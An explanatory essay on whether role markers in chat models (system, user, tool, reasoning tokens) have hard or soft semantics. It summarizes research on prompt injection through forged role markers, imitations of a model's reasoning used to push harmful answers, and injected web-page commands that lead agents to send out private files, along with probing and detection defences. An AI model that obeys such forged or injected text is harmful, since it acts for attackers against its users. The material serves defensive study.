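# Can learned role markers carry hard semantics in neural networks?

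## What would it mean for a role marker to have hard semantics?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Before each reply, the application around the model collects the developer's instructions, the user's questions, web pages that a tool has fetched, the model's own earlier answers and anything else the reply may depend on, and joins them into one sequence. To keep the pieces apart, it puts a role marker in front of each one. A role marker is a special token or short run of tokens that labels the text after it as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text.

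Developers want these labels to determine how much authority each piece of text has. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the order in which roles prevail when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Researchers call such an order an instruction hierarchy. Among other things, it should prevent prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a source without authority, such as a sentence hidden in a web page, as an instruction to follow.

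A role marker has hard semantics if its effect on behaviour holds for every possible input, by construction or by proof. It has soft semantics if it makes a behaviour more likely but other input can outweigh it. A strong enough tendency is sufficient for most purposes, but not for security, because an attacker searches for unusual inputs and needs to find only one that outweighs the marker.

### A chat as one string

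Suppose that a user types "What is the capital of Peru?", gets the answer "Lima.", and then types "And of Chile?" On the screen these are separate bubbles, each in its place and colour. The model receives a single line. With italic words standing in for the markers, it runs like this:

> *system text begins* Answer briefly. *message ends* *user text begins* What is the capital of Peru? *message ends* *assistant text begins* Lima. *message ends* *user text begins* And of Chile? *message ends* *assistant text begins*

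The line stops just after a marker that opens an assistant message, so the most likely continuation is an answer. After the model produces "Santiago.", the application adds it to the line, waits for the user's next message, and sends the whole line again. The instruction to answer briefly never appeared on the user's screen.

A program called the chat template joins a list of messages, each with a role attached, and turns them into tokens, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. OpenAI distributes a software package that does this for the gpt-oss models. In their format, a role marker consists of a reserved token that starts the message, followed by the name of the role as an ordinary word and a second reserved token that opens the content. A reserved token is one that the developer set aside in the vocabulary for this purpose.

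A tokenizer converts the line into numbers before the model processes it. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries, and the reserved start token is number 200006, according to *HarmonyError*, a forum thread for the model-serving program vLLM. *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide to the format, shows a short reply as a list of 36 numbers. The seven above 200,000 are reserved tokens. The role name that follows the start token is number 173781, an ordinary vocabulary entry.

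Roles can also nest. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, shows a conversation in which the assistant's message contains reasoning, the reasoning contains a tool call, and the tool's answer comes back inside the same reasoning. The format allows this, but the released models do not yet produce it. If they did, text from the outside world would appear in the middle of the model's private reasoning, with a pair of markers separating the two.

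### The path of a marker through the network

The network first looks up the token's integer ID in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is an embedding, the vector that represents that token as it enters the network. In the gpt-oss models, each vector has 2,880 numbers. After the look-up, the network works only with the vector. Vectors can be more or less similar, whereas an integer such as 200006 either equals another integer or doesn't.

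*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied forged markers in tool results, using the fact that a tokenizer can encode the same twelve characters as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. It found that the reserved token's influence came from its single learned vector. The average of the six ordinary vectors could not replace that vector, but on Llama-3.1 the vector of the nearest ordinary token could, and forged markers regained their effect.

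Next comes attention, the operation by which one position draws on others. For each pair of positions the network computes a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

share of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score of j) over all tokens j)

These shares are the attention weights. An example is a string of three tokens, a marker that opens user text followed by "Delete" and "everything". The scores below are invented to show how much the third position draws from each token.

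| Token | Score | e^score | Share | New score | e^score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User marker | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| "Delete" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| "everything" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

The position then adds up vectors computed from the three tokens, each weighted by its share. Suppose the marker's vector has a 1 in a direction that stands for "user text" and the other two have a 0 there. The third position then gets 0.665 in that direction with the first set of scores and 0.117 with the second. The marker's own score is the same in both cases, but "Delete" scores higher in the second, which reduces the marker's share because the shares must sum to 1. The gpt-oss models relax this last condition slightly by adding a learned term to the denominator, which lets a head (one of 64 parallel attention units in each layer)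 draw on no token at all.

The three-token example shows that a marker's influence takes the form of a quantity added to other quantities. But it covers only one attention head, which is too little to show whether a full network's computations could together implement an exact rule. After attention, each layer applies a further computation to every position separately, which can amplify a weak signal into a strong one, and the smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers.

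The vector that a position holds at a given layer is its activation. By the last layer, the activation at the end of the string contains some information from the markers, some from the words, and a good deal from their combinations. The network turns this activation into one score for each vocabulary entry, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Softmax gives no entry a probability of exactly zero. *Apertus 1.5* got an exact zero for image and audio tokens by deleting the rows that would have computed their scores in the final step.

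### From typed labels to reserved tokens

Nobody designed the system of role markers as a whole. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces it to the GPT-3 period, around 2020, when a model given the question "What is 1+1?" might well continue with "What is 2+2?" People found they could get answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. This worked because the training text contained many dialogues in that format.

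With ChatGPT in 2022, software began adding the labels that users had previously written themselves. According to Microsoft's documentation of the format, called Chat Markup Language, OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on special tokens that delimit the parts of the prompt. Other developers then introduced their own formats. Google's *Gemma* (2024) report describes control tokens that the tokenizer reserves for roles and turns, and notes that the model can produce coherent text without them, although the text will very likely be worse. These markers therefore change the probabilities of the model's outputs rather than switch a capability on.

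Developers added more roles as needs arose. The tool role first returned the results of simple function calls and now carries nearly everything an agent (a model that acts through tools) reads from outside. The reasoning role gave models a scratchpad separate from the answer. The gpt-oss format added "channels" within the assistant role to separate reasoning, tool calls and final answers. Even the recent additions often solve mundane problems. *Apertus 1.5* replaced the plain brackets around tool output with reserved tokens because brackets merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different vocabulary entries, which made it hard for the training software to tell which tokens to leave out of the learning signal.

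Switching from typed labels to reserved tokens did add a security benefit, at least in principle, because an application could keep a reserved token for itself, whereas anyone can type "User:".

### Four properties behind the word "boundary"

When people say that markers draw a boundary between instructions and data, they may mean any of four things.

Exclusive writing means that only the application, not outside text, can place the marker in the input. This is a property of the software in front of the network. Recoverability means that someone can work out the marked role from the network's activations, for instance with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from them. Recognition also requires the network's own internal representation of who is speaking to follow the marker rather than the style or content of the text. Enforcement means that the network's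 behaviour follows the marked role whatever the text says.

A network can encode a role without enforcing it. For example, it could copy the marked role into an unused part of every activation and never use it again. A probe would read the role perfectly, but the role would have no effect on the network's behavior. A role can also be enforced without the network recognizing it. If an application refuses to carry out any tool call after the model has read a web page, then no web page can trigger one, however badly the network confuses its sources. But enforcement by the network alone requires that the role be recoverable at the point where it matters, because if the network is to answer two inputs that differ only in a marker differently, its activations must differ somewhere.

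Without exclusive writing, better enforcement would make a forged marker more valuable, because a network that obeyed markers perfectly would obey forged ones too. There are signs of this in practice. In every pair of models that Zhan and colleagues compared, the instruction-trained version favoured reserved markers more strongly than the version without that training.

#### Making exclusive writing strict

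Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, whose assistant marker is token 32001. If a user types the marker's characters into a message, the tokenizer by default converts them to 32001 too, so the network receives the same token it would have received from the application. With one option switched on, the tokenizer converts the characters to six ordinary tokens instead (529, 29989, 465 and so on). Willison hoped that the standard function for applying a chat template would solve the problem, and asked for confirmation.

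*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. All 256 converted typed markers into the reserved numbers by default, and 99.6% also did so through the template function. The option that Willison described still left 56.6% of them open to forgery, because it splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations do not declare the markers for tool results and reasoning. Developers can have innocent reasons for this omission. The *Apertus 1.5* developers left the two reasoning markers undeclared so that they would survive conversion back to text and other programs could find them. The model's tokenizer maps a typed "think" tag to the same reserved number as the real marker.

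Applications can also clean the input. *StruQ* (2024), a defence that trains a model on reserved delimiters, adds a filter that removes imitations of the delimiters from user data. But filters can interfere with tasks on text that legitimately contains markers. Yang and colleagues tested 200 such tasks, such as copying the text or counting the markers. Deleting the markers from the input left accuracy at 2.2%, and replacing them with look-alike characters left it at 24.1%.

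Yang and colleagues' own proposal removes the path from text to marker altogether. A tokenizer normally checks text against a table of special strings first. The researchers keep two versions of the tokenizer, and the one that handles message content has an empty table, so no string can produce a reserved number. The template inserts the reserved numbers directly rather than as text. If E(t) is the set of numbers that the content tokenizer can produce from a text t, and C is the set of reserved numbers, then E(t) and C share no members for any t. On the same 200 tasks, accuracy was 59.9%, because every character of the message reaches the model unchanged.

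That is exclusive writing in its strict form, but the guarantee fails if a caller can submit token IDs instead of text. *Apertus 1.5* addresses a related gap by having its training template write an empty system block when a conversation has no system message, so user text cannot occupy that position.

#### What remains open

A strict tokenizer does not change the network's weights. Yang and colleagues tested the consequences by injecting instructions into five open-weight models whose system message stated only the task. Instructions that did not imitate a marker succeeded 62.5% of the time. Instructions inside a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time when the markers were encoded with the real reserved numbers, and 92.8% of the time when the strict tokenizer encoded them as ordinary characters. Misspelled markers, which no tokenizer would convert, reached 93.0%, so text that only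 resembled a boundary was enough to raise the success rate. For forged system messages, the strict tokenizer even increased the success rate, from 46.9% to 68.0%.

Zhan and colleagues found a larger effect from the reserved number. They kept the characters of a forged marker fixed, changed only the encoding, and matched the number of extra tokens. Ordinary encoding lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In Qwen3-8B the difference was 8 points, but it grew to 50 when they suppressed the model's reasoning, in which it had been identifying the forged turn from its wording. The two groups measured different things: Zhan and colleagues counted calls to an attacker's tool, while Yang and colleagues counted appearances of a string in the output. Yang and colleagues also saw a larger effect when the system message told the model to treat user content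 as data. In that setting, removing the reserved numbers lowered the success rate of forged turns on Llama-3.1-8B from 98.3% to 50.0%. Most likely, the reserved number matters most where plain text is no longer enough for the forgery to succeed. A strict boundary would have to keep attack success near zero in every case, and neither set of results shows this.

It is no safer to assume that a network recognizes who is speaking from the role marker. Ye and colleagues trained probes on identical passages under different markers and found that writing style could override the marker in the network's representation of the speaker.

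### Tendency, tested rule, exact rule

Claims of enforcement also differ in strength. "The model obeys the system message" can mean that the marker makes the model more likely to obey, that the model obeyed in every case tested, or that it obeys for every possible input.

A role marker can strongly affect a model's behavior and still have only soft semantics, because other text can override it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong claim inside their own reasoning, then presented a byte-for-byte identical claim under another role. The rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant increase in ten of twelve settings. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in its own reasoning but rejected it in 86.7% of 30 cases when it came in a system memory block. Part of such gains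 came from having any visible boundary around the claim, and part from the role label itself. By default, the models adopted a wrong claim from an outside role at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking removed that resistance.

A perfect test score is better evidence, but still limited. If an attack fails on all of 296 test items, about the number that Yang and colleagues used, its true success rate is below roughly 1% with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that future inputs resemble the test items, but attackers have no reason to choose inputs that do. In the same study, Ministral-3-8B, when given the warning about user content, resisted every plain injected instruction but followed the same instruction in 99.0% of forged turns.

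Testing cannot cover every input, because a vocabulary of 201,088 entries allows about 10^530 different strings of just 100 tokens. A claim about all of them must rest on an argument from how the system works.

The tokenizer experiments illustrate the difference. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations on the text of markers, with altered case, spacing and characters, and checked how many produced a reserved number. By default, 27.3% did. Filters that delete known marker strings reduced this to zero, as did the strict tokenizer. The filters were only shown to work on the strings tested, and somebody may yet find another that gets through. The strict tokenizer didn't need the test, because it cannot produce a reserved number from any string.

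### The end-of-text token and the causal mask

Some special tokens do have effects that hold without exception, and it is instructive to see where those come from.

A language model produces one token at a time. A program called the decoding loop runs the network, picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This usually continues until the text reaches a length limit or the model produces an end-of-sequence token, as described in Hugging Face's *Text generation*. The loop compares each new token with a short list of token IDs and stops if it finds a match. The list is stored in a configuration file, and for Llama 3 chat models it contains 128001, 128008 and 128009, according to Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*.

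The token stops the text because ordinary code checks for it. The network learns only a tendency to emit it at the right point. These separate roles are visible when the code has the wrong list of stop tokens. In *Not stopping after first generation*, a discussion thread about Llama 3, users describe a model that repeatedly said goodbye, emitted its end-of-turn token and opened another assistant message. The token was in the right place each time, but it was missing from the software's list, and adding it solved the problem. On Hugging Face, two users of gpt-oss-120b did the reverse and removed the token that ends a tool call, number 200012, from the list so that the model could make several calls in a row. It did, but then it often kept generating until it exceeded its maximum input length.

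A rule of this kind applies every time, even when the model is only quoting a marker. To reproduce a marker, the model has to emit its reserved number, and some of those numbers cause the loop to end the reply. When Yang and colleagues asked models to copy a passage containing markers under standard tokenization, accuracy was 6.8%.

The causal mask is stricter still, and it operates inside the network. Models that generate text from left to right let each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the three-token example, "Delete" can draw on the user marker and itself, but not on "everything", which comes later. Before softmax, the network replaces the score for "everything" with minus infinity, whatever that score was. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, "everything" gets a share of exactly 0. The other two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, get shares of 0.731 and 0.269.

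The exactness holds at every layer of the network. At the first layer, the activation at a position depends only on the embeddings up to that position. At the second, it depends only on first-layer activations up to that position, which contain nothing from later tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every layer above. Computer security calls this property noninterference, meaning that changing one input cannot change a given output at all. (Rounding can still vary slightly with how the hardware groups its calculations, but no information about the later token gets through.) Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length, also get their meaning from masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them as masked in attention, so the network doesn't need to learn to ignore them.

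The causal mask and the decoding loop's rule for halting on listed tokens don't depend on training, so both would work just as well in a network with random weights. A system marker in that network would have no special meaning, because it would be one arbitrary vector among 200,000.

In a standard model the system marker gains no such support later on. The decoding loop does not use it to pick the next token, and the attention mask depends on the order of positions, not their roles. The same *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes role markers as delimiters "that the model learns to parse", so any effect they have as markers must come from training. Because the system text comes first, the causal mask prevents later user text from changing its activations. But the reply comes after both and draws on both, in proportions that depend on their content. Developers would have to change the model or the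 code around it to add attention masks based on trust instead of order, and decoding loops that restrict a reply according to the source of a request.

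## Does the network's sense of who is speaking follow the marker?

The network's sense of who is speaking follows the marker when the text gives no other clue. A marker in front of a neutral passage leaves a trace in the activations, and in some models that trace affects what the model does next. But when a passage sounds like one role and carries the marker of another, the network usually follows the style, at least in the four open models in which Ye and colleagues compared the two.

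### Separating the marker from the style

A linear probe takes the activation at one token and computes a score for each role. If h is the activation, w_r a list of learned weights for role r, and b_r a learned constant, then

score of role r = w_r · h + b_r

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The obvious way to train such a probe is on real chats, where every token already has a role. The trouble is that marker and style nearly always agree in real chats. Text after a user marker tends to be a question or a request, and text after a reasoning marker tends to be an analysis of one. A probe could label almost every token correctly from the style alone, and its accuracy would say nothing about the marker.

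Ye and colleagues therefore trained their probes on text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages from two large collections of web text and wrapped every passage in each of five role markers (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). This gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. Because the words were the same under all five markers, the probes could not use them to guess the role. They trained a separate probe for each layer, using only the activations of the passage and not those of the marker tokens.

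In many chat formats the reasoning sits inside the assistant's message, so the final answer always comes after a reasoning block. A probe might therefore learn a token's position instead of its role. To control for this, the researchers put random filler of varying length into the reasoning block and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

A token's reasoning score is the probability that the probe gives to the reasoning marker, and the user score, tool score and so on are defined the same way. The researchers used a probe only if it accurately labeled unseen neutral text and also picked out the roles in ordinary, correctly marked conversations, which were absent from its training data.

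Identical wording prevents the probe from picking up style from its training data, but the main finding is that style still affects the probe's score.

### One conversation under three sets of markers

The most detailed test uses a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b answers two questions from a beginner. Ye and colleagues ran the same words through the model with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user markers. The table gives the average score, at a middle layer, that each kind of text received for its original role.

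| Markers | Reasoning text: reasoning score | User text: user score | Assistant text: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| All inside user markers | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the markers barely changed the scores, so the scores don't depend on the marker alone. In the last row, every token was marked as user text, yet the average user score was only 2% for the reasoning text and 1% for the assistant text. Something in the wording shifted the activations in the same direction as a real reasoning marker does, and the user marker did little to counteract it.

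The researchers extended the test from one chat about tomatoes to 200 conversations from two public datasets, using gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They kept the human messages and had each model write the replies, so that the assistant text would be in that model's style. Then they wrapped everything in tool markers. An agent faces the same situation when a web page contains a sentence phrased like a user's request. User-style text had a user score of 76 to 88%, compared with 84 to 100% under the correct markers, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. The wrong marker affected assistant-style text even less, and its assistant score was 85 to 98%. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

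Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify roles by style and that the boundary between roles does not exist in the activations. The first claim fits their data well, but the second goes too far, because the marker also affects their scores. In gpt-oss-120b, user-style text had a user score about 23 times its tool score under user markers, and only about 8 times under tool markers. In gpt-oss-20b, the ratio fell from well over 1,000 to about 9. These are ratios of averages and therefore rough, but they suggest that the marker shifts the balance between roles, by a great deal in gpt-oss-20b, without outweighing style. The unmarked text often scored in between, as expected if the marker and the style both contribute to the activation and the style contributes more.

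### Position and the system role

Style matters less for the system role, since system messages come in every kind of prose, and position seems to matter instead. Ye and colleagues stripped the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly marked, at the hundredth token. The unmarked text at the start had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the unmarked text around it. Even when the system message came first, its score dropped quickly from one token to the next.

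The probe could not have learned this from its own training, where position was unrelated to the label. The model must have learned it, presumably because system text comes first in nearly every chat it was trained on, so position is a convenient shortcut. The researchers suggest that this explains the older puzzle of why system messages lose influence as they grow longer. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one model and one message, and developers differ a lot in how they train on system text.

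### From scores to successful attacks

A score that predicted nothing about behaviour would be a curiosity. Ye and colleagues compared it with attack success in two settings.

In the chat setting, user messages contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for answering a harmful request. On gpt-oss-20b, these imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The researchers then had another model rewrite each imitation to make the same argument without the characteristic wording. The reasoning score fell to 29% and the user score rose to 63%, so the probe now mostly assigned the text its true role. Across six OpenAI models, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. When the researchers grouped all 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b by reasoning score, the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest-scoring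 group 90%.

The quality of the argument made little difference. Imitations succeeded 60% of the time with openly absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones, so the models probably did not evaluate the argument as they would an outsider's claim.

In the agent setting, a web page returned as tool output contained a command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same, varied the text around it with 212 templates, and measured the user score on the words of the command only. Over 1,000 trials, the command's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source of the command made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by user score.

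Those templates might have been better attacks for reasons unrelated to the user score. To check, the researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success changed with the user score when the claimed role was held constant. The coefficient on the user score was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30, so a score 10 percentage points higher went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high.

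### What the edits establish

In the rewriting experiment, the researchers intervened on the wording, and both the reasoning score and the success rate fell. If the rewriting preserved the argument as intended, the change in wording caused both drops. This does not show that the lower score caused the lower success rate. The plain version might have lowered the score and separately made the models more suspicious.

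The climb from 9% to 90% also needs care, because the 626 attempts combine 313 original imitations, which had high scores and mostly succeeded, with 313 rewritten ones, which had low scores and mostly failed. A steep curve would appear even if the score did not predict success within either half. The regression makes the agent trials stronger evidence on this point, though templates with the same claimed role still differ in format and phrasing.

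Showing that the role representation itself drives the attacks would require keeping the text fixed and changing the activations along the probe's direction, but Ye and colleagues changed the text. Their account of the mechanism is the most natural reading of the results, though I think the evidence for its last step, from the activations to the behaviour, is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, provide a partly independent check in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B and tested how well the system score separated 2,000 prompts containing an injected instruction from 1,000 harmless ones on each model. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing. For successful attacks, AUROC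 was 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma, compared with 0.631 and 0.757 for failed attacks. Successful attacks look more like system text inside the model than failed ones, though the difference on Gemma is small.

A detector based on another signal did better. It uses the shift of certain attention heads away from the user's task when an injection succeeds, and it reached 0.949 and 0.887 on successful attacks. Role confusion may be one step toward a successful attack, with much of the outcome determined afterward. Gupta and Tembey also describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B that separates recognizing an injection from resisting it. In 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognized the risk and still took a non-defensive action 47% of the time, so better recognition would not have been enough in those cases.

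The range of models is another limit. The four that Ye and colleagues probed are open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can probe the activations of the leading closed models. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an extended account of the work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), reports that every model tested separates user from assistant text well along a linear direction, but that fewer separate reasoning cleanly. The tomato conversation therefore ran on an unusually favourable model. The paper adds that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitations of their reasoning, apparently because they detect that the text doesn't sound like their own. If so, these models still use style to identify their reasoning, but apply a stricter test.

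### Could a cleaner trace exist elsewhere?

A linear probe finds directions that separate its training examples, but it does not find every place where the network stores the information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, A and B. A reasoning marker adds 1 to each, a user marker adds nothing, and reasoning-like style adds 5 to A and nothing to B.

| Text | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
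| Neutral, user marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, reasoning marker | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasoning style, user marker | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Training on neutral text doesn't favor either coordinate, so the probe may well use their sum and classify anything above 1 as reasoning. It would then classify the last row as reasoning too, with high confidence. But B encodes the marker exactly, and a later layer that read only B would never make this mistake. To find B, the probe would need training examples in which style and marker disagree.

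*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses a design of this kind for a related question. Its probes distinguished whether a command inside a user message served as an instruction or as data, with the command written either plain or in quotation marks. The strictest test reversed the link between role and format from training to evaluation, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail. On 1,440 prompts per model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only surface features got 0.508. Networks can evidently represent a role separately from at least one misleading surface cue. But the role in this experiment was set by the message's wording rather than a special token, so the result shows that a coordinate like B is possible, not that role markers have one.

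### Why the marker is almost never lost

A mathematical result implies that some trace of the marker almost surely survives in the network's activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The theorem covers prompts that differ only in a role marker.

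The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and asks for which weights θ they would collide. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token activation, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

h is zero exactly when the two activations coincide. The network's components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts first differ at some early token, such as a marker, one can set an attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on that token. The activations then differ, so h is not zero everywhere, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of making the two activations coincide.

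Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent cannot move the weights into a collision in any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step is a real-analytic map that, except on a set of measure zero, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it. The weights therefore keep a continuous distribution and still avoid the collisions.

The theorem has exceptions. If a developer gave the system and user markers the same embedding, no later computation could distinguish them. Quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid, also breaks the theorem's assumptions. Strictly speaking, the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular stored model, because a computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, and any finite set has measure zero. Particular models therefore have to be tested. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of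 comparisons in six language models and found no collisions.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise reports that no two prompts in large test sets produced identical activations in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even when the activations were rounded to 8 bits. However, the activations of the most similar pairs moved closer together with longer contexts and coarser rounding, so a marker thousands of tokens back may leave a tiny but nonzero difference.

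Role markers are therefore almost certain to be recoverable in principle. This result is of limited use, because the theorem applies equally to a system marker and a comma. It guarantees that the activations differ, but not the size or direction of the difference, or that any later layer responds to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from activations to output probabilities, which implies that swapping a marker almost surely changes the model's predictions at least slightly. The same reasoning applies to changing any word of an injected instruction.

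According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), injectivity means that recovery has one correct answer, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the activations at every position. It works from left to right, tries candidate tokens at each step, and keeps the one whose activation matches. An outside program can run this search, but a network about to write its next token has only its remaining layers, which do what they learned to do in training.

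The results of Ye and colleagues therefore mean that style has a larger effect than the marker along the directions where markers normally register. The marker cannot have vanished, since its own position still holds it and later positions can draw on it there.

### A trace that models use

Researchers can test causally whether a network uses the trace by editing its activations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, did this to study how models distinguish their own messages from everyone else's. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in an assistant, a user and a system message, in 25 open models. Only the chat template marked a description as the model's own or someone else's, since the models had not necessarily written any of them.

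In 13 of the 25 models, the assistant version stood apart from the other two. The researchers measured this by dividing the distance between the user and system versions of a text by the average distance from the assistant version to those two. In Qwen3.8-27B, this ratio was 0.98 for the embeddings of the three role names, which are almost equally far apart. After the first layer, the ratio for the message text was 0.26, so the user and system versions were much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In the other 12 models, the assistant version did not stand apart, although the three versions still differed.

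When asked who had written the message, seven models, all among the 13, named themselves more often for their own messages than for other messages. The remaining six carried the trace but did not use it to answer the question, so a recoverable trace does not guarantee recognition.

Li and colleagues then edited the trace in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They replaced an assistant message's values along only those directions with the values from the user version. After this edit, no model named itself as the speaker more than 7% of the time, whereas gpt-oss-20b had done so 77% of the time before. The reverse edit made models name themselves as the speaker of messages with a user marker, though the effect was weak in some models. Equally large edits in random directions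 had much less effect. After the edit, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers.

The same edits also changed behaviour in a guessing game where the model was never asked who wrote what. In one message, the writer said it had picked a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if it didn't. Five of the seven model configurations could play the game well enough to test, and wherever the edits changed the model's role, the change was in the predicted direction.

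So markers have a causal effect inside these networks, including gpt-oss-20b. This is consistent with the tomato conversation, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose texts without first or second person, role names or instructions, so the marker had to compete with no other cues to the speaker. They also found that the marker's effect can depend on small formatting details. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of claiming its own messages fell from 79% to 10%.

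### The same error under different roles

The relabelling experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose main results appeared earlier, tests how strongly markers affect ordinary behaviour. The researchers planted a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the model continued without correcting it. They then repeated the wrong claim in a user message, a tool result or a system message and asked the model to check its work. Each setting had 30 tasks. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply explicitly called the claim wrong, including replies that Qwen2.5-72B had written.

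The researchers ran their most thorough controls on arithmetic with Qwen2.5-72B. One table collects the results, which show how much of the gain comes from the role.

| Where the claim appeared again | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In plain brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| In a tag with no role | 40.0% |
| In a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
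| In a user message | 43.3% |
| In a tool result | 43.3% |
| In a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Repetition alone did little, so the models weren't merely responding to a hint about where to look. A visible boundary with no role label did more. But the user message beat the best unlabelled boundary by only one task out of 30, and the system role with a nonsense tag did no better than the unlabelled boundaries. The large improvement came with the tag "memory", an ordinary word inside the message and not a role marker. On this model and task, the role marker by itself had little effect distinguishable from chance.

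Llama-3.3-70B provides stronger evidence that the marker matters. The model rejected the claim in 60% of the arithmetic tasks when it came in a user message, but in 3.3% when the same claim came in a tool result. On puzzles about the order of five items, the rates were 93.3% and 26.7%. Both versions put the claim in a separate outside message, so a visible boundary cannot explain the gap. However, the tool message also named a calculator as its source, which may have made the arithmetic look trustworthy.

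These rates measure whether a model says the claim is wrong, not whether it answers correctly. Without relabelling, the two large open models answered 70 to 77% of the arithmetic tasks correctly, and changing the role made no significant difference. In the tool condition, Llama almost never mentioned the error but still answered 86.7% of the tasks correctly. Models that already flag their own errors also have less to gain from relabelling. The model gpt-oss-20b did so in 76.7% of cases, and no role raised that rate significantly.

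Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of Qwen2.5-72B and did not find it. A linear probe on the averaged final-layer activations predicted with 57.3% accuracy whether the model would reject the claim, the same accuracy as always guessing the more common outcome. Relabelling shifted the activations slightly, but the change that mattered may be in earlier layers, or at single positions that averaging would hide.

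A short sum has hardly any style, so here too the text offered few cues that could compete with the role marker. The researchers tested one other competing cue, the instruction to trust the claim without checking it. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, the model adopted a wrong claim from a system memory block in one task out of 30. When the researchers added the instruction and left the claim and its role unchanged, the model did so in 21 out of 30. When the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, the rate was 83.3% without any such instruction.

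## What decides when system and user instructions conflict?

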